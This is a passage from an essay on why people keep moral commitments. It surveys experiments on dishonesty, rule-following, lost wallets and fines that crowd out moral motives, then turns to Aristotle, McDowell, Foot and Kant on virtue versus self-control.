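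Only two of the theories survived all four tests, and both combine a wish to be honest with a wish to be seen as honest. In a simple version, the value of making a report is

money − c (if the report is a lie) − s × q,

where c is a fixed cost of lying, q is the share of liars among people who make the same report, and s measures how much you mind looking like one of them. This can explain the students who falsely reported a 4. Suppose that half of the people who report a 5 are lying, and 40% of those who report a 4. Moving from 4 to 5 gains you one franc but makes you 10 percentage points more likely to look like a liar. If s is more than 10 francs, you stop at 4. It also means that an honest person who rolled a 5 pays for other people's lies, because their true report looks suspicious.

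This makes sanction accounts harder to judge. Wanting to look honest is a concern for reputation, yet these people cared how they looked to experimenters who would never know their names and couldn't reward or punish them. The fixed cost c is just as hard to interpret, because Abeler and colleagues allow that it could come from moral or religious reasons, self-image, or reluctance to defy the person asking. The experiments didn't remove the prospect of guilt, so we can't tell participants who wanted to avoid feeling bad from those who cared about the truth. But a theory that relies only on the risk of getting caught predicts that everyone will claim the maximum, and most people didn't.

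### Obeying a pointless rule

Lying is wrong by most people's standards, so someone who reports a bad roll may be responding to a moral reason. In *Why people follow rules*, Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025) tested a rule that people had no such reason to follow. In experiments with 14,034 people, most of them online, participants moved a circle across a screen, past a red traffic light, to a finishing line. They started with 20 units of money, worth $1 in total, and lost one unit every second. The instructions said "The rule is to wait" until the light turned green, which took 12 seconds, but also that people could go at any time and would earn more by hurrying. Waiting cost participants about half their earnings and helped nobody.

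Even so, 70% waited. Some may not have been paying attention, because the figure fell to 58% among people who first had to answer questions about what waiting would cost. It was about 60% when the experimenters replaced the traffic light with an abstract symbol. Anonymity made little difference. About 60% of students in a Nottingham laboratory also waited, even though the experimenters knew who they were.

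Many people's willingness to wait depended on how many others waited, even though they were alone. Gächter and colleagues asked participants what they would do in five cases, ranging from almost nobody else waiting to almost everybody waiting. On average, 36% would wait if almost nobody else did, and 60% would if almost everybody did. About 23% would wait in all five cases, which is the best estimate of how many people respected the rule whatever others did.

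Seeing others break the rule had a similar effect. In a second round, 77% of people who were still alone waited. When a group of two or more included one rule-breaker, obedience fell by about eight percentage points, and when people watched six others all jump the light, it fell to 55%. Watching others obey raised obedience very little. A later experiment with 7,033 people, *Group identity and peer effects in rule‐following* (2025), also found that people broke the rule more often after seeing someone else break it, whether or not that person belonged to their own group. In the urn experiments, by contrast, beliefs about other people's reports had no effect. One possible reason is that people have little reason to follow a pointless rule if others don't, whereas lying is still dishonest even if everyone does it.

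Gächter and colleagues then added sanctions, which allows a direct test of Becker's inequality. In these versions, breaking the rule also cancelled a $1 donation to the Red Cross, and this alone raised obedience from 55% to 61%. A person who broke the rule might also lose all their earnings for the round. Waiting cost 50–60% of those earnings, so somebody who cared only about money and didn't mind risk should have waited only if the chance of punishment was higher than that. Obedience was 62% when the chance of punishment was 10% and 78% when it was 90%, rather than the 0% and 100% expected if everyone were like that.

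The sanction account correctly predicts how punishment changes compliance, but it underestimates how many people comply without punishment. The weak punishment, which still left people better off breaking the rule, had almost no effect, while the strong one led another 16% of participants to obey. However, most of those who obeyed under the threat of strong punishment would probably have obeyed without it.

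The experiments show that many people will accept a small cost because a rule requires it, even when nobody will enforce the rule. But not all of this obedience should be treated as moral commitment. The participants had no moral duty to obey a traffic light on a screen, and Gächter and colleagues warn that people also follow rules that require them to do harm.

### Lost wallets

People in a laboratory know that someone is studying them. Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues (2019), in *Civic honesty around the globe*, avoided this by handing in 17,303 supposedly lost wallets in 355 cities in 40 countries. A research assistant gave each wallet to an employee at a bank, hotel, post office, museum or police station, said they had found it in the street, asked the employee to take care of it and left. The wallets were transparent, so the employee could see a grocery list, a key, business cards with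 the owner's email address and, in some wallets, money.

Employees contacted the owners of 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those containing the equivalent of $13.45. The increase appeared in 38 of the 40 countries, although the overall rate ranged from 14% in one country to 76% in another. In the United States, Britain and Poland, where the experimenters also tried $94.15, the rate was 46% with no money, 61% with $13.45 and 72% with $94.15.

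Only 18% of 299 members of the public and 29% of 279 leading economists correctly predicted this rise in the American results. On average, the public guessed that the rate would fall from 73% to 65% and then to 55% as the money increased. The economists' predictions were more accurate, but on average they still expected a slight fall. The public seem to have assumed, as Glaucon did, that self-interest would grow with the amount of money and outweigh concern for the owner.

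The effect of the money did not depend on whether there were security cameras or other people in the room, or on how strict American states' laws on lost property were. This is evidence against fear of discovery as the explanation, even though the assistant had seen the employee take the wallet. Surveys also found no evidence that people expected a bigger reward for returning more money. The employees who wrote to the owners did not keep the cash for themselves. When the experimenters collected some of the wallets, more than 98% of the money was still there.

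Cohn and colleagues think that people dislike seeing themselves as thieves, and that keeping a wallet feels more like theft when it contains more money. People in their surveys agreed that keeping more money would feel more like theft. In the inequality G > p × L + C, the internal sanction C has to grow faster than the gain G, at least for some people and over this range. The result therefore fits a sanction account, but only one in which the finder already thinks that taking the money would be stealing.

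The effect of the key is harder to explain this way. The key was useful only to the owner, and the people surveyed thought keeping the money would feel at least as much like stealing without a key in the wallet as with one. Yet employees returned wallets with a key 9.2 percentage points more often than wallets with the same money and no key. Some of them seem to have been thinking about a stranger who couldn't get into his house. A sanction theorist could say that they would have felt guiltier about locking him out, but as Butler argued, it is hard to see why they would unless they cared about him a little.

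The experiment counted only emails, and someone who doesn't write may be busy rather than dishonest. FORRT's *Civic honesty around the globe*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one replication, by Yang and colleagues in China, and classes its outcome as mixed. About as many people sent emails as in the original, but the researchers recovered more wallets than the emails would suggest. So the national rankings may reflect email habits as much as honesty. The effect of adding money is less open to this objection, because it comes from comparing people within the same country.

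### Does everyone have a price?

Averages can hide large differences between people. If a higher reward tempts a tenth of a group to start cheating and scares another tenth into stopping, the average will not move. Hilbig and Thielmann (2017), in *Does everyone have a price?*, therefore had each person report many die rolls at different stakes, some above €100, to estimate how that person responded to the amount.

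They found four kinds of people. "Brazen liars" cheated for almost any amount, while "corruptible individuals" cheated more as the reward rose. "Small sinners" cheated for small sums but tended to stop when the sums became large. Others didn't cheat at all, even for the largest rewards. Larger rewards make corruptible people cheat more and small sinners cheat less, so the two effects offset each other in the average, which may be one reason why Abeler and colleagues found so little effect of stakes.

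People who refuse €100 to misreport a die roll behave very differently from those who lie for a few cents, even though both groups faced the same risk of getting caught. The honest group might still lie for a larger sum, and no experiment can rule that out, because researchers can offer only so much money. The sum needed may also depend on who benefits. Thielmann and colleagues, who study lies told to protect a wrongdoer, cite consistent evidence that people lie more readily when others profit too, and suggest that loyalty can make a lie easier to justify.

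The psychologist Daniel Batson studied people who want to be fair until fairness means giving something up. He told participants to assign two tasks, one to themselves and one to another person. One task offered a chance to win raffle tickets and the other was dull. He gave them a coin and mentioned that most people think flipping it is the fairest way to decide. About half flipped it, in private, and roughly nine in ten of them gave themselves the good task, though following the coin would have given it to only about half.

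Someone who only wanted the raffle tickets had no reason to flip the coin. These people apparently wanted to have used a fair method and still get the good task. In a later version of the experiment, people who faced a mirror while they decided followed the coin much more closely, which suggests that the earlier participants had partly been trying to look fair to themselves.

Batson calls this moral hypocrisy, and in *Why Don't Moral People Act Morally?* distinguishes it from "overpowered integrity", in which a person sincerely means to do right but gives up when he sees what he would have to sacrifice. Both people end up with the raffle tickets. If being fair required less sacrifice, the person with overpowered integrity would be fair, while the hypocrite would still prefer to look fair and win. Batson reports evidence of both. The hypocrite is an ideal case for a sanction theorist, because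 concern about how he looks restrains him. But hypocrisy also requires a standard of fairness that he thinks he ought to meet.

### Findings that did not hold up

Some of the most famous results in research on honesty were wrong. In 2008 Mazar, Amir and Ariely reported that people stopped inflating their scores on a puzzle test after trying to remember the Ten Commandments. When 19 laboratories repeated the experiment ten years later, they found no effect. In 2012 Shu and colleagues reported that people fill in forms more honestly if they sign at the top instead of the bottom. The same researchers failed to reproduce this result in 2020, and the journal retracted the paper in 2021 after outsiders showed that one of its experiments, on mileage reported to a car insurer, used fabricated data. Another journal has since retracted a study that claimed cheating makes people more creative.

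Both the commandments and the signature were supposed to be easy ways to make people more honest by reminding them of their morals. The basic finding that many people decline to cheat doesn't depend on either, and dozens of research groups have reproduced it with dice and coins. The exact percentages are less certain, because Gerlach and colleagues found signs of publication bias in almost all measures of dishonesty, meaning that some results were more likely to be published than others.

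How much people cheat in an experiment also depends on its design. *Experimental evidence of the effect of financial incentives and detection on dishonesty* describes a test with ten puzzles that were all secretly impossible, so every claim to have solved one was false. With no real risk of detection, participants overclaimed by only about 14% on average, and by less when the pay was higher. Some of them may have suspected a trick and claimed less as a result. Gerlach and colleagues found less cheating in experiments that deceived participants.

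### Small sums and strangers

In most of these experiments, people gave up little money by being honest. Most of the students in Zurich gave up no more than five francs by telling the truth, a group offered triple stakes gave up no more than 15, and the largest rewards in the other studies were around $100. The trustee with the secret deposit stands to lose a hundred times that by returning it, and in Kant's version he has hungry children. Small sums may make people look better than they are, because they can keep a clear conscience by giving up only a few francs. Small sums could also make people look worse, since someone who would never rob a friend may not think that taking a few francs from a university's research budget matters.

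In most die-roll studies, people who cheat take money from the experimenter. In almost a dozen of the studies that Abeler and colleagues collected, the money came from another participant instead, and people behaved much the same. But that participant was also a stranger, and nobody in these experiments had made a promise to a friend or had to keep one for years while their circumstances got worse.

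Some evidence suggests that the results carry over to ordinary life. Abeler and colleagues cite several studies in which people who cheated in such tasks also tended to cheat outside the laboratory, though how consistent a person's character is across situations is a larger question. But Gerlach and colleagues found more dishonesty in laboratories than in the field, so the Zurich students may have been less honest than they would be elsewhere, and a person who falsely reports a 5 for a few francs might still return a wallet.

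## When payments and fines weaken a moral motive

The inequality G > p × L + C adds the fear of punishment to the guilt a person would feel, C. It assumes that a bigger fine raises L and leaves C unchanged. Economists call this assumption separability, meaning that an incentive adds to a person's moral motives without changing them.

Suppose arriving half an hour late to collect your child is worth $10 to you, but you would feel $12 worth of guilt about keeping the teacher waiting. You come on time. Now suppose there is also a $3 fine for lateness. If the fine leaves your guilt unchanged, as separability assumes, the guilt and the fine add up to $15, and you have even more reason to be punctual. But if the fine reduces your guilt to $5, the total is only $8, and you come late. This weakening of a moral or intrinsic motive by a payment, fine or threat is called crowding out.

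*Motivation Crowding Theory* (Frey and Jegen, 2000) adds this possibility to the standard economic model of effort. An incentive has the usual price effect, but it can also weaken or strengthen a person's existing motive, and the outcome depends on which effect is larger. Once the guilt is gone, a fine can't weaken it further, so in the example any fine above $10 would bring you back on time.

### The day-care fine

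*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports the best-known test, a 20-week count of late pick-ups at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, in 1998. The centres closed at four o'clock, and a teacher had to stay with any child whose parents were late. The parents' contract did not say what would happen if they were late. In the fifth week, six centres chosen at random posted notice of a fine of 10 shekels, about $2.70, for a delay of ten minutes or more. A babysitter at the time earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. Parents paid the fine to the owner with their monthly bill, and the teachers got nothing extra.

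Late pick-ups doubled at the six centres that introduced the fine, from an average of 8.0 a week beforehand to 16.4 while it was in force. The centres withdrew the fine in week 17 without giving a reason, and the average over the last four weeks was 18.7. At the four centres that never had a fine, the average fell from 10.0 to 9.2 and then to 8.3 over the same periods. So removing the fine did not restore punctuality, at least in the first month.

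Some economists doubted the data. Econlib quotes the game theorist Ariel Rubinstein, who complained in 2005 that nobody had checked the research assistants' records and that he was not allowed to talk to the teachers. The first draft of Gneezy and Rustichini's *A Fine is a Price* (1998) lists a seventh fined centre, where lateness hardly changed. The published paper leaves it out and mentions two centres with incomplete records, presumably including this one. Including it makes little difference, since the average still rises from 7.8 to 14.9.

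Gneezy and Rustichini answered Rubinstein in *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005) by repeating the experiment in ten centres. This time they recorded each family separately and got the managers' permission for Rubinstein to call them. Lateness again rose under the fine, and it rose further after the fine ended. The families who had been late most often before the fine increased their lateness the most. The second result makes the first more credible, but the same two people ran both studies, and the second is only a short unpublished report. A commenter on *Freakonomics asks why is there so much fraud in academia* (2024), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, points to an online survey in which people who imagined such a fine said it would make them more punctual. But people also wrongly predicted what finders would do with lost wallets, so what they say about an imagined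 fine is weak evidence of how they would respond to a real one.

### Offers that put people off

Payments can backfire too. In the 1990s the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked 305 Swiss residents whether they would accept a nuclear waste site in their community, and 50.8% said yes. When they asked again with compensation for every resident, only 24.6% agreed. Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013) reports that the amount offered made no difference, and that support in a second survey of 206 people fell from 41.0% to 27.4%.

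The same people answered both questions, so some of them may have been reacting to the sudden mention of money. The Swiss result is probably an extreme case, since other studies found a weaker effect or the opposite one. In *Public Attitudes toward Siting a High-Level Nuclear Waste Repository in Nevada*, Kunreuther, Easterling and colleagues (1990) found that offering yearly payments did not significantly reduce opposition among 1,001 Nevadans. In *Does Financial Compensation Increase the Acceptance of Power Lines?*, Simora, Frondel and Vance randomly assigned offers to Germans and found that personal compensation lowered acceptance, while compensation for the whole community had no effect. But in a randomised experiment on nuclear waste, Bonev, Emmenegger and colleagues found that incentives made people less inclined to enjoy the benefits of nuclear energy while refusing to live near the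 waste.

Offering money seems most likely to offend people when they regard what they are giving up as sacred. In *Sacred bounds on the rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) presented Israelis and Palestinians with hypothetical peace deals that gave up something they held sacred. In an account published by Library of Social Science (2016), Atran gives the example of Palestinians giving up sovereignty over Jerusalem, or the refugees' claim to return, in exchange for a state. Palestinians opposed the deal more when it also included substantial long-term aid for every Palestinian family. Across the experiments, material offers increased violent opposition to compromise, but opposition fell when the other side made a symbolic concession over its own sacred values.

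A symbolic concession made these people less rigid, even though it brought them no money or land. They were more open to a change in how their adversary treated them than to a bribe. This resembles the difference between responding to reasons and yielding to rewards, although not every commitment in the study was admirable, since some of the people who held them supported violence.

Promising children a reward for something they enjoy can reduce their interest in it. Structural Learning's *Overjustification Effect* describes a study by Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett (1973) of 51 preschool children who liked drawing. Some were promised a certificate for drawing, some received the same certificate as a surprise, and the rest got nothing. A week or two later, when no certificates were offered, the children who had been promised one spent about 9% of their free play drawing, compared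 with 17% or 18% in the other two groups. The study shows that a reward can weaken an intrinsic motive, but moral motives might behave differently because drawing is a pleasure, not a duty.

### Why an incentive might backfire

Gneezy and Rustichini's first explanation does not involve morality. Before the fine, parents did not know what the owner might do if they were persistently late. She might even have expelled their child. Suppose a parent thought there was a 1 in 50 chance of expulsion each time they were late, and valued the place at 2,000 shekels. The expected loss from being late was then 40 shekels. A 10-shekel fine suggested that the owner was mild and would do nothing worse, so the expected loss fell to 10 shekels. Parents could test this gradually, which fits the slow rise in lateness over the first few weeks, and they still knew it after the fine ended.

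If this is right, fines should not backfire where everyone already knows the worst that can happen. It also means that the Haifa study alone can't show that a moral motive weakened, because completely selfish parents could have behaved the same way. Offers of money can also carry information. A large payment for hosting nuclear waste might suggest that the waste is dangerous, though few residents agreed when Frey and Oberholzer-Gee asked them about this.

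The explanation in the paper's title is that parents began to see lateness as something they could buy. A teacher who stays late unpaid is doing parents a kindness they shouldn't take advantage of, but once there is a price, they can buy as much of the teacher's time as they like. This explains why lateness rose better than why it stayed high after the fine ended, since parents might have gone back to seeing staying late as a kindness. To explain why they didn't, Gneezy and Rustichini have to add another rule, "Once a commodity, always a commodity".

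If people treat a fine as a price, it should matter who receives the money. Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019), in *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, paid people in advance to do a task. Anyone who broke the contract kept the pay but left a partner with extra work. Requiring them to compensate the partner did not change average performance, because people who generally cared about others did less of the work and more selfish people did more. When the fine went to the experimenter instead, so that nobody could think of it as compensating the partner, the people who cared about others kept the contract more often than they did with no fine.

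This is good evidence that some people treat compensation as permission. It is harder to reconcile with *Fee vs Fine*, in which a penalty for taking money led some people to behave worse and others to stop. The penalty did about the same damage whether it was called a fee or a fine, and more people stopped when it was called a fee. If the penalty did damage only because people felt they were buying permission, calling it a fee should have done more damage.

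In *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (2006), Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole suggested that a reward can also weaken a moral motive by making a good deed weaker evidence of a person's character. Suppose that without payment, 30% of generous people and 3% of everyone else give blood. Seeing someone donate then multiplies the odds that they are generous by ten. If payment raises the share among everyone else to 20% and leaves the share among generous people at 30%, seeing someone donate multiplies those odds by only 1.5. People who donate partly to show others or themselves that they are generous then have less reason to donate.

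On this account, rewards should do the most harm when others can see both the deed and the payment, and less harm when people can gracefully decline the money. In a Swedish experiment by Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson (2008), offering about $7 reduced the share of women willing to become blood donors from 52% to 30%. When women could give the money to charity, the share was 53%. The payment had no significant effect on men.

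Psychologists have mostly favoured an explanation based on autonomy, which later became part of self-determination theory. People who feel that a reward is controlling them stop seeing the activity as their own choice. Frey and Jegen add that an incentive can hurt people's self-esteem if they take it as a sign that nobody noticed they were already willing. The autonomy explanation accounts for why the surprise certificate did no harm: the children didn't know about it while they were drawing, so they couldn't feel controlled by it. It also implies that an intervention people experience as supportive should strengthen their motive. Frey and Jegen describe a patient who ignored her doctor's warnings about skipping her blood-pressure pills, even after several trips to the emergency room. She started taking them when a new doctor asked what time of day would suit her best.

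Different mechanisms probably matter in different cases. The information explanation fits the Haifa case well but does little to explain the Jerusalem case, where people seem to have recognised an attempt to buy something from them and refused.

A sanction theorist could accept all this and say that the size of C depends on the fine, but they would then need to explain why. A parent who has paid may feel less guilty because she thinks she has settled up, and a refugee may feel angrier because he thinks someone has put a price on his home. Their feelings depend on what they take the act to mean. Ordinary payoffs don't work this way, since a $20 note doesn't lose its value when somebody offers you another $5. If an added reward can shrink a moral motive, that motive is not just another payoff to add to the rest.

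### Rewards that worked

Researchers have long disagreed about how often crowding out happens. In 1994 the psychologists Judy Cameron and David Pierce combined the results of many reward experiments, and two years later Cameron and Robert Eisenberger concluded that the harm was "largely a myth". Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan replied in 1999 with their own meta-analysis, which found that tangible rewards reliably reduced interest in tasks that people had enjoyed, by a moderately large amount. According to Frey and Jegen, who side with Deci's group, the earlier reviews had left out nearly a fifth of the relevant studies as outliers, misclassified others, used the wrong control groups, and included dull tasks, for which people had no intrinsic motive to lose.

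In a 2001 review with Katherine Banko, Cameron and Pierce still called the idea that rewards do pervasive harm a myth. But they found that people lost interest in interesting tasks when they expected a tangible reward that was only loosely tied to how well they did. Interest rose when people were rewarded for dull tasks or praised for interesting ones. The disagreement therefore narrowed. Both sides accept that promising a reward can make an enjoyable task less interesting, and they disagree mainly about how widely this applies.

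Field trials of blood donation, the classic moral case, have mostly contradicted Richard Titmuss's argument in *The Gift Relationship* (1970) that paying donors would destroy their willingness to give. Frey and Jegen admit that he had no serious evidence for it. When Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim worked with the American Red Cross to offer people gift cards worth $5, $10 or $15, more people gave blood, especially for the larger cards, although some of them would otherwise have given at a different place or time. Unlike the fine in Haifa, the offer had no lasting effect after it ended. In a 2013 review of the field evidence, the same economists found that 18 of 19 incentives had increased donations.

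Donations can rise even when some donors' motives weaken, because new donors who come for the gift card can outnumber old ones who feel insulted and stop giving. But if the cards had done much lasting damage to those motives, donations should have fallen below their old level once the cards were gone.

### Punishment that reassures the willing

Fines can also support a moral motive. In an experiment by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter (2000), each member of a group of four had 20 tokens and could put any number into a common pot. Each token in the pot paid 0.4 tokens to every member, so it returned 1.6 to the group in total but left the giver 0.6 worse off. Without punishment, contributions fell towards zero over ten rounds. When members could pay to fine one another, contributions rose and stayed high.

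Fear of fines explains some of this. But many people will do their share if others do theirs, like some of the participants at the traffic light. Punishing cheats reassures these people that they won't be the only ones contributing. Mizuho Shinada and Toshio Yamagishi (2007) separated reassurance from fear by exempting some people from punishment. The exempt people still contributed more when the rest of their group could be punished.

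Fining late parents seems to have worked in the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine. Deschamps and Pénin (2014) report in *La construction d'une sanction* that late pick-ups of children from the town's 32 leisure centres fell from about 159 a month to 96 after fines began in 2013. The town had consulted parents first, and it justified the fine by the trouble that lateness caused the staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude the children of the worst offenders. Deschamps and Pénin argue that punctuality had rested partly on each parent's belief that other parents were punctual, and that a suitable sanction can protect such a norm.

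There was no comparison group, and the town did all these things at once, so nobody can tell which of them worked. The threat of exclusion in Asnières may have mattered a good deal. Parents in Haifa faced no such threat, and the fine suggested to them that nothing worse would happen.

Using sanctions to reassure people can also backfire. Deschamps and Pénin cite experiments by Laetitia Mulder and colleagues in which sanctions reduced cooperation among people who had initially trusted one another. A fine gives you some hope that neighbours who already cheat will stop, but if you had assumed they were honest, it may be the first sign you get that they aren't.

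## Virtue and self-control

If a fine or a payment can weaken a moral motive, we need an account of what that motive is. Aristotle (384–322 BC) gave the most influential one. He thought two people could do the same right act but differ in character, because one does it gladly and the other has to force himself.

Someone who gladly keeps a moral commitment when breaking it would benefit them has virtue, which is a stable disposition to see what matters in a situation, care about it and act on it for the right reasons. Someone who must overcome a contrary desire to keep the commitment has continence. Aristotle ranked continence below virtue, although many people would give more credit to the person who struggled.

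### Four trustees

In *Characters Other Than Virtue and Vice*, Book VII of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle also describes incontinence, in which a person's desire overcomes their judgment, and vice, in which desire and judgment both favor doing wrong. The four conditions would look like this in people each secretly holding a dead friend's $10,000.

| Condition | Thinks the heirs should have it | Wants to keep it | Sends it | Regrets the choice |
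|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtue | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Continence | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Incontinence | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Vice | No | Yes | No | No |

Aristotle compares the incontinent person to a city that has good laws and never applies them, and the vicious person to a city that applies bad ones. Sextilius, who kept the inheritance meant for his friend's daughter, was vicious in this sense if he really had no regrets.

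Socrates denied that anyone could know what was right and do something else. Aristotle replied that people in the grip of a passion know what is right only in the way a drunk knows the verses he recites. A trustee in that state might say aloud that the money he is counting belongs to the heirs without taking in what he is saying.

Aristotle reserved the strict sense of "incontinent" for people who give in to bodily pleasures such as food and sex. He said that people are incontinent about money only by resemblance. Philosophers now usually apply the distinction between virtue and self-control to every kind of temptation, as Haug (2022) notes in *Silencing, Psychological Conflict, and the Distinction between Virtue and Self-Control*.

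### Becoming just by acting justly

Aristotle thought nobody is born virtuous. In *Moral Virtue*, the second book of the *Ethics*, he says that you could throw a stone upwards ten thousand times without training it to rise, but that people can change with practice. They become builders by building and just people by acting justly. Philosophers call this habituation.

Learners need guidance, because practising the harp can make someone a bad harpist as well as a good one. A father might tell his daughter to return a borrowed toy, then praise her if she does and scold her if she doesn't. Aristotle compares punishment to a medicine that cures a disease by its opposite, because it uses pain to correct a taste for the wrong pleasures. The aim is for the child to enjoy and dislike the right things, so if she still resents returning the toy, she has further to go. Eventually, she should return things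 because doing so is noble (*kalon* in Greek), meaning fine or admirable in itself, apart from any use it has.

Aristotle argues that people can become just by doing just acts, against the objection that only people who are already just can do them. He points out that a pupil can write a grammatical sentence by luck, or because a teacher prompts her, before she knows any grammar. Likewise, a child can do what a just person would do before she is just. To do it as a just person does, she must also know what she is doing, choose it for its own sake and act from a settled character.

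This explains how practice can begin, but it is harder to explain how practice makes a child just. A child who returns toys for praise might, after ten years, only have become very good at getting praise. Burnyeat (1980), in *Aristotle on learning to be good*, suggests that practice lets learners confirm for themselves what they first took on trust. A child hears that sharing is just, shares because her parents make her, and gradually comes to enjoy it. She then knows from experience that sharing is worthwhile, although she may not be able to explain why until much later. Burnyeat means enjoyment of the just act itself, which a sweet for good behaviour would not produce.

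If a learner can enjoy an act as just only once she loves justice, her enjoyment can't be the source of that love. Scholars disagree about how Aristotle could avoid this circularity. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Marta Jimenez's *Aristotle on Shame and Learning to Be Good*, Jimenez thinks that learners have a slight love of the noble from the start, and that shame develops it by making them care whether decent people think well of their character. The reviewer objects that wanting honour is different from loving what is noble, and that Aristotle credits nature only with giving us the capacity to become good. Hampson, in *The Learner's Motivation and the Structure of Habituation in Aristotle*, argues that learners don't need a virtuous motive at the start, because doing the acts lets them discover something they couldn't learn by watching others.

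Hampson's answer seems the most promising because it breaks the circle. A girl who sulkily returns a toy for her father's praise may see how relieved its owner is and find that she cares about that, apart from the praise. Hampson's answer doesn't explain why another child would see the same relief and not care.

Repetition alone may also not be enough to develop virtue. Krettenauer and Stichter (2023), in *Moral Identity and the Acquisition of Virtue*, treat virtue as a skill that people improve by attempting what they can't yet do and correcting their mistakes. They imagine someone who breaks a promise, feels guilty and makes amends, but keeps repeating the mistake. This person has moral feelings but lacks the motive to improve. Krettenauer and Stichter think that wanting to be a moral person provides this motive, but say that the idea still needs testing.

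### Whether the money counts at all

If habituation has made the trustee virtuous, he could weigh the $10,000 against the heirs' claim and decide that the claim matters more. *Virtuous Construal*, a 2019 paper by Louise Vigani, illustrates this way of thinking with a dinner host who would like more chocolate cake. She accepts that the taste is a reason to eat another piece, but fairness to her guests overrides it.

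McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, argues that virtuous people don't weigh what virtue requires against reasons to do otherwise. Imagine a soldier who counts the danger he is in as a reason to run, but has a better reason to stay. He presumably feels an inclination to run that is as strong as the weight he gives the danger, and he has to overcome it to stay. That makes him continent, so if virtue is different from continence, a brave soldier must be doing something other than weighing. McDowell concludes that when a situation clearly requires the brave soldier to stay, the requirement silences the danger. He still values his life, but in that situation he doesn't see the risk to it as any reason to leave.

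The difference matters when the gain can grow. If a trustee gives the heirs' claim the same weight as $15,000, he will send them the money when he holds $10,000 but keep it when he holds $20,000. If he gave their claim infinite weight, no sum would make him keep the money, but he would still be tempted, and more so by a bigger sum. If the claim silences the money, the size of the sum makes no difference, because the money never enters his reasoning.

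McDowell needs to explain why an incontinent trustee keeps the cash despite seeming to see the same facts. Following Aristotle, he says the desire for money blurs the incontinent trustee's view, and he thinks this is partly true of the continent trustee too. He also limits silencing to clear requirements, so if your friend's instructions had been vague, your own needs might count for something.

### Feeling the loss

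Virtuous acts can involve real losses. Haug discusses an example from the philosopher Anne Margaret Baxley, in which a loyal son turns down an attractive job to look after his ailing parents and is pained by the harm to his career. In another, from Marcia Baron, a man at an accident has to leave his injured wife in pain while he saves a stranger who would otherwise die. It would be strange to think less of him for being upset. Kant's ruined trustee has hungry children, and if he felt no distress at sending the money, he would be a worse father and no better as a trustee.

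Baxley thinks that virtuous people can feel such losses without being tempted to avoid them. Haug doubts that this position is stable. He argues that if a loss is real and the person feels it, we have no principled reason to deny that they might also want to avoid it, since feeling a loss and wanting to avoid it tend to go together in human beings. Virtue and self-control would then differ only in degree. Vigani proposes a compromise in which the requirement silences the loss only when the person is deciding what to do, so they can still mourn it. Haug replies that this treats what they gave up as both valuable and not valuable.

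Haug is probably right about many temptations, but he underestimates how easily someone can feel regret without temptation. You can wish that you owned your neighbour's house, and be right that you would be happier in it, without feeling any urge to forge the deeds. The trustee can also grieve over his children's hunger without seeing the heirs' money as a means of feeding them. *Virtue and Continence* defends the similar view that something can be valuable to a person without adding any value to the situation in which they have to act.

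We tend to say that good acts deserve more credit when they are hard, but also that a really good person finds them easy. In her essay *Virtues and Vices* (1978), Philippa Foot suggested reconciling these views by asking where the difficulty comes from. If honesty is hard for a man because he is poor, or because nobody would detect the theft, being honest takes more virtue. If it is hard because he covets other people's property, he is less than fully honest. By this test, the secrecy and the hungry children make returning the deposit more admirable, while wanting the money for its own sake counts against the trustee.

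People's everyday judgments partly agree with this. In *Discipline and Desire*, Berman and Small (2018) asked 217 students to rate how virtuous a man was. Some judged a dieter who refused a dessert, and rated him more virtuous if he had wanted it (6.6 out of 9) than if desserts had never appealed to him (5.1). Others judged a husband who turned down his wife's sister, and rated him less virtuous if he had felt tempted (5.6) than if he never had (6.7). Wanting to betray your wife reveals more about your values than wanting cake does, because it reflects how you regard her.

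In another of their experiments, people considered two men who had each given a kidney to a sibling. They thought the man who had felt tempted to refuse was less virtuous. This does not fit Foot's test well, because reluctance to lose a kidney seems to come from the size of the sacrifice rather than a flaw in the donor. However, Berman and Small also cite earlier research by Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom in which people thought better of those who overcame a temptation.

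### Duty without inclination

Kant gives the person who struggles more credit than Aristotle does. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he describes a man who enjoys helping others. Kant says this kindness deserves praise and encouragement but has no true moral worth. Then the man suffers a grief so deep that other people's troubles no longer move him. Although he has no wish to help them, he tears himself out of his numbness and does so because it is his duty. Kant says this act is the first to have genuine moral worth.

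The man's grief, like the secrecy of the deposit, removes one possible motive and lets us see whether another is left. So Kant need not mean that a good deed is better if you dislike doing it. He distrusts sympathy because it leads to right acts only by luck. The philosopher Barbara Herman gives the example of a sympathetic person who sees someone struggling with a heavy load at the back door of an art museum late at night and feels an immediate urge to help, but the load may be stolen art.

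Foot answers that sympathy is part of the virtue of charity, so a person who helps out of sympathy shows more of that virtue than one who helps only from duty. But she notices that Kant's man is grieving, a circumstance that makes kindness harder, so by her own test he needs more virtue to act well. She and Kant therefore both admire him, for different reasons. They disagree about a man who is cold by nature and helps only from duty. Kant thinks such a man can show the highest worth of character, while Foot would say he lacks part of the virtue of charity.

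Kant's other example, in the *Critique of Practical Reason*, is about fear. A man claims that he can't resist his lust when he has the chance to satisfy it. Kant asks whether he would still give in if he would be hanged outside the house right afterward. Presumably he would control himself, as Becker's inequality predicts when the loss is enormous and certain. Kant then asks whether the same man could refuse the prince's order to give false testimony or be hanged, and the man admits that he could. His love of life would overcome any desire for pleasure, so if he really could refuse, something other than a desire for pleasure must be able to move him.

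Kant concludes that a man ordered to give false testimony on pain of death knows he can refuse because he knows he ought to. A sceptic could reply that the man doesn't know this, and point out that many people have signed false statements under much weaker threats. Even if Kant is right, he has shown only that refusing is possible, not how a frightened man would manage it.

### Resolutions

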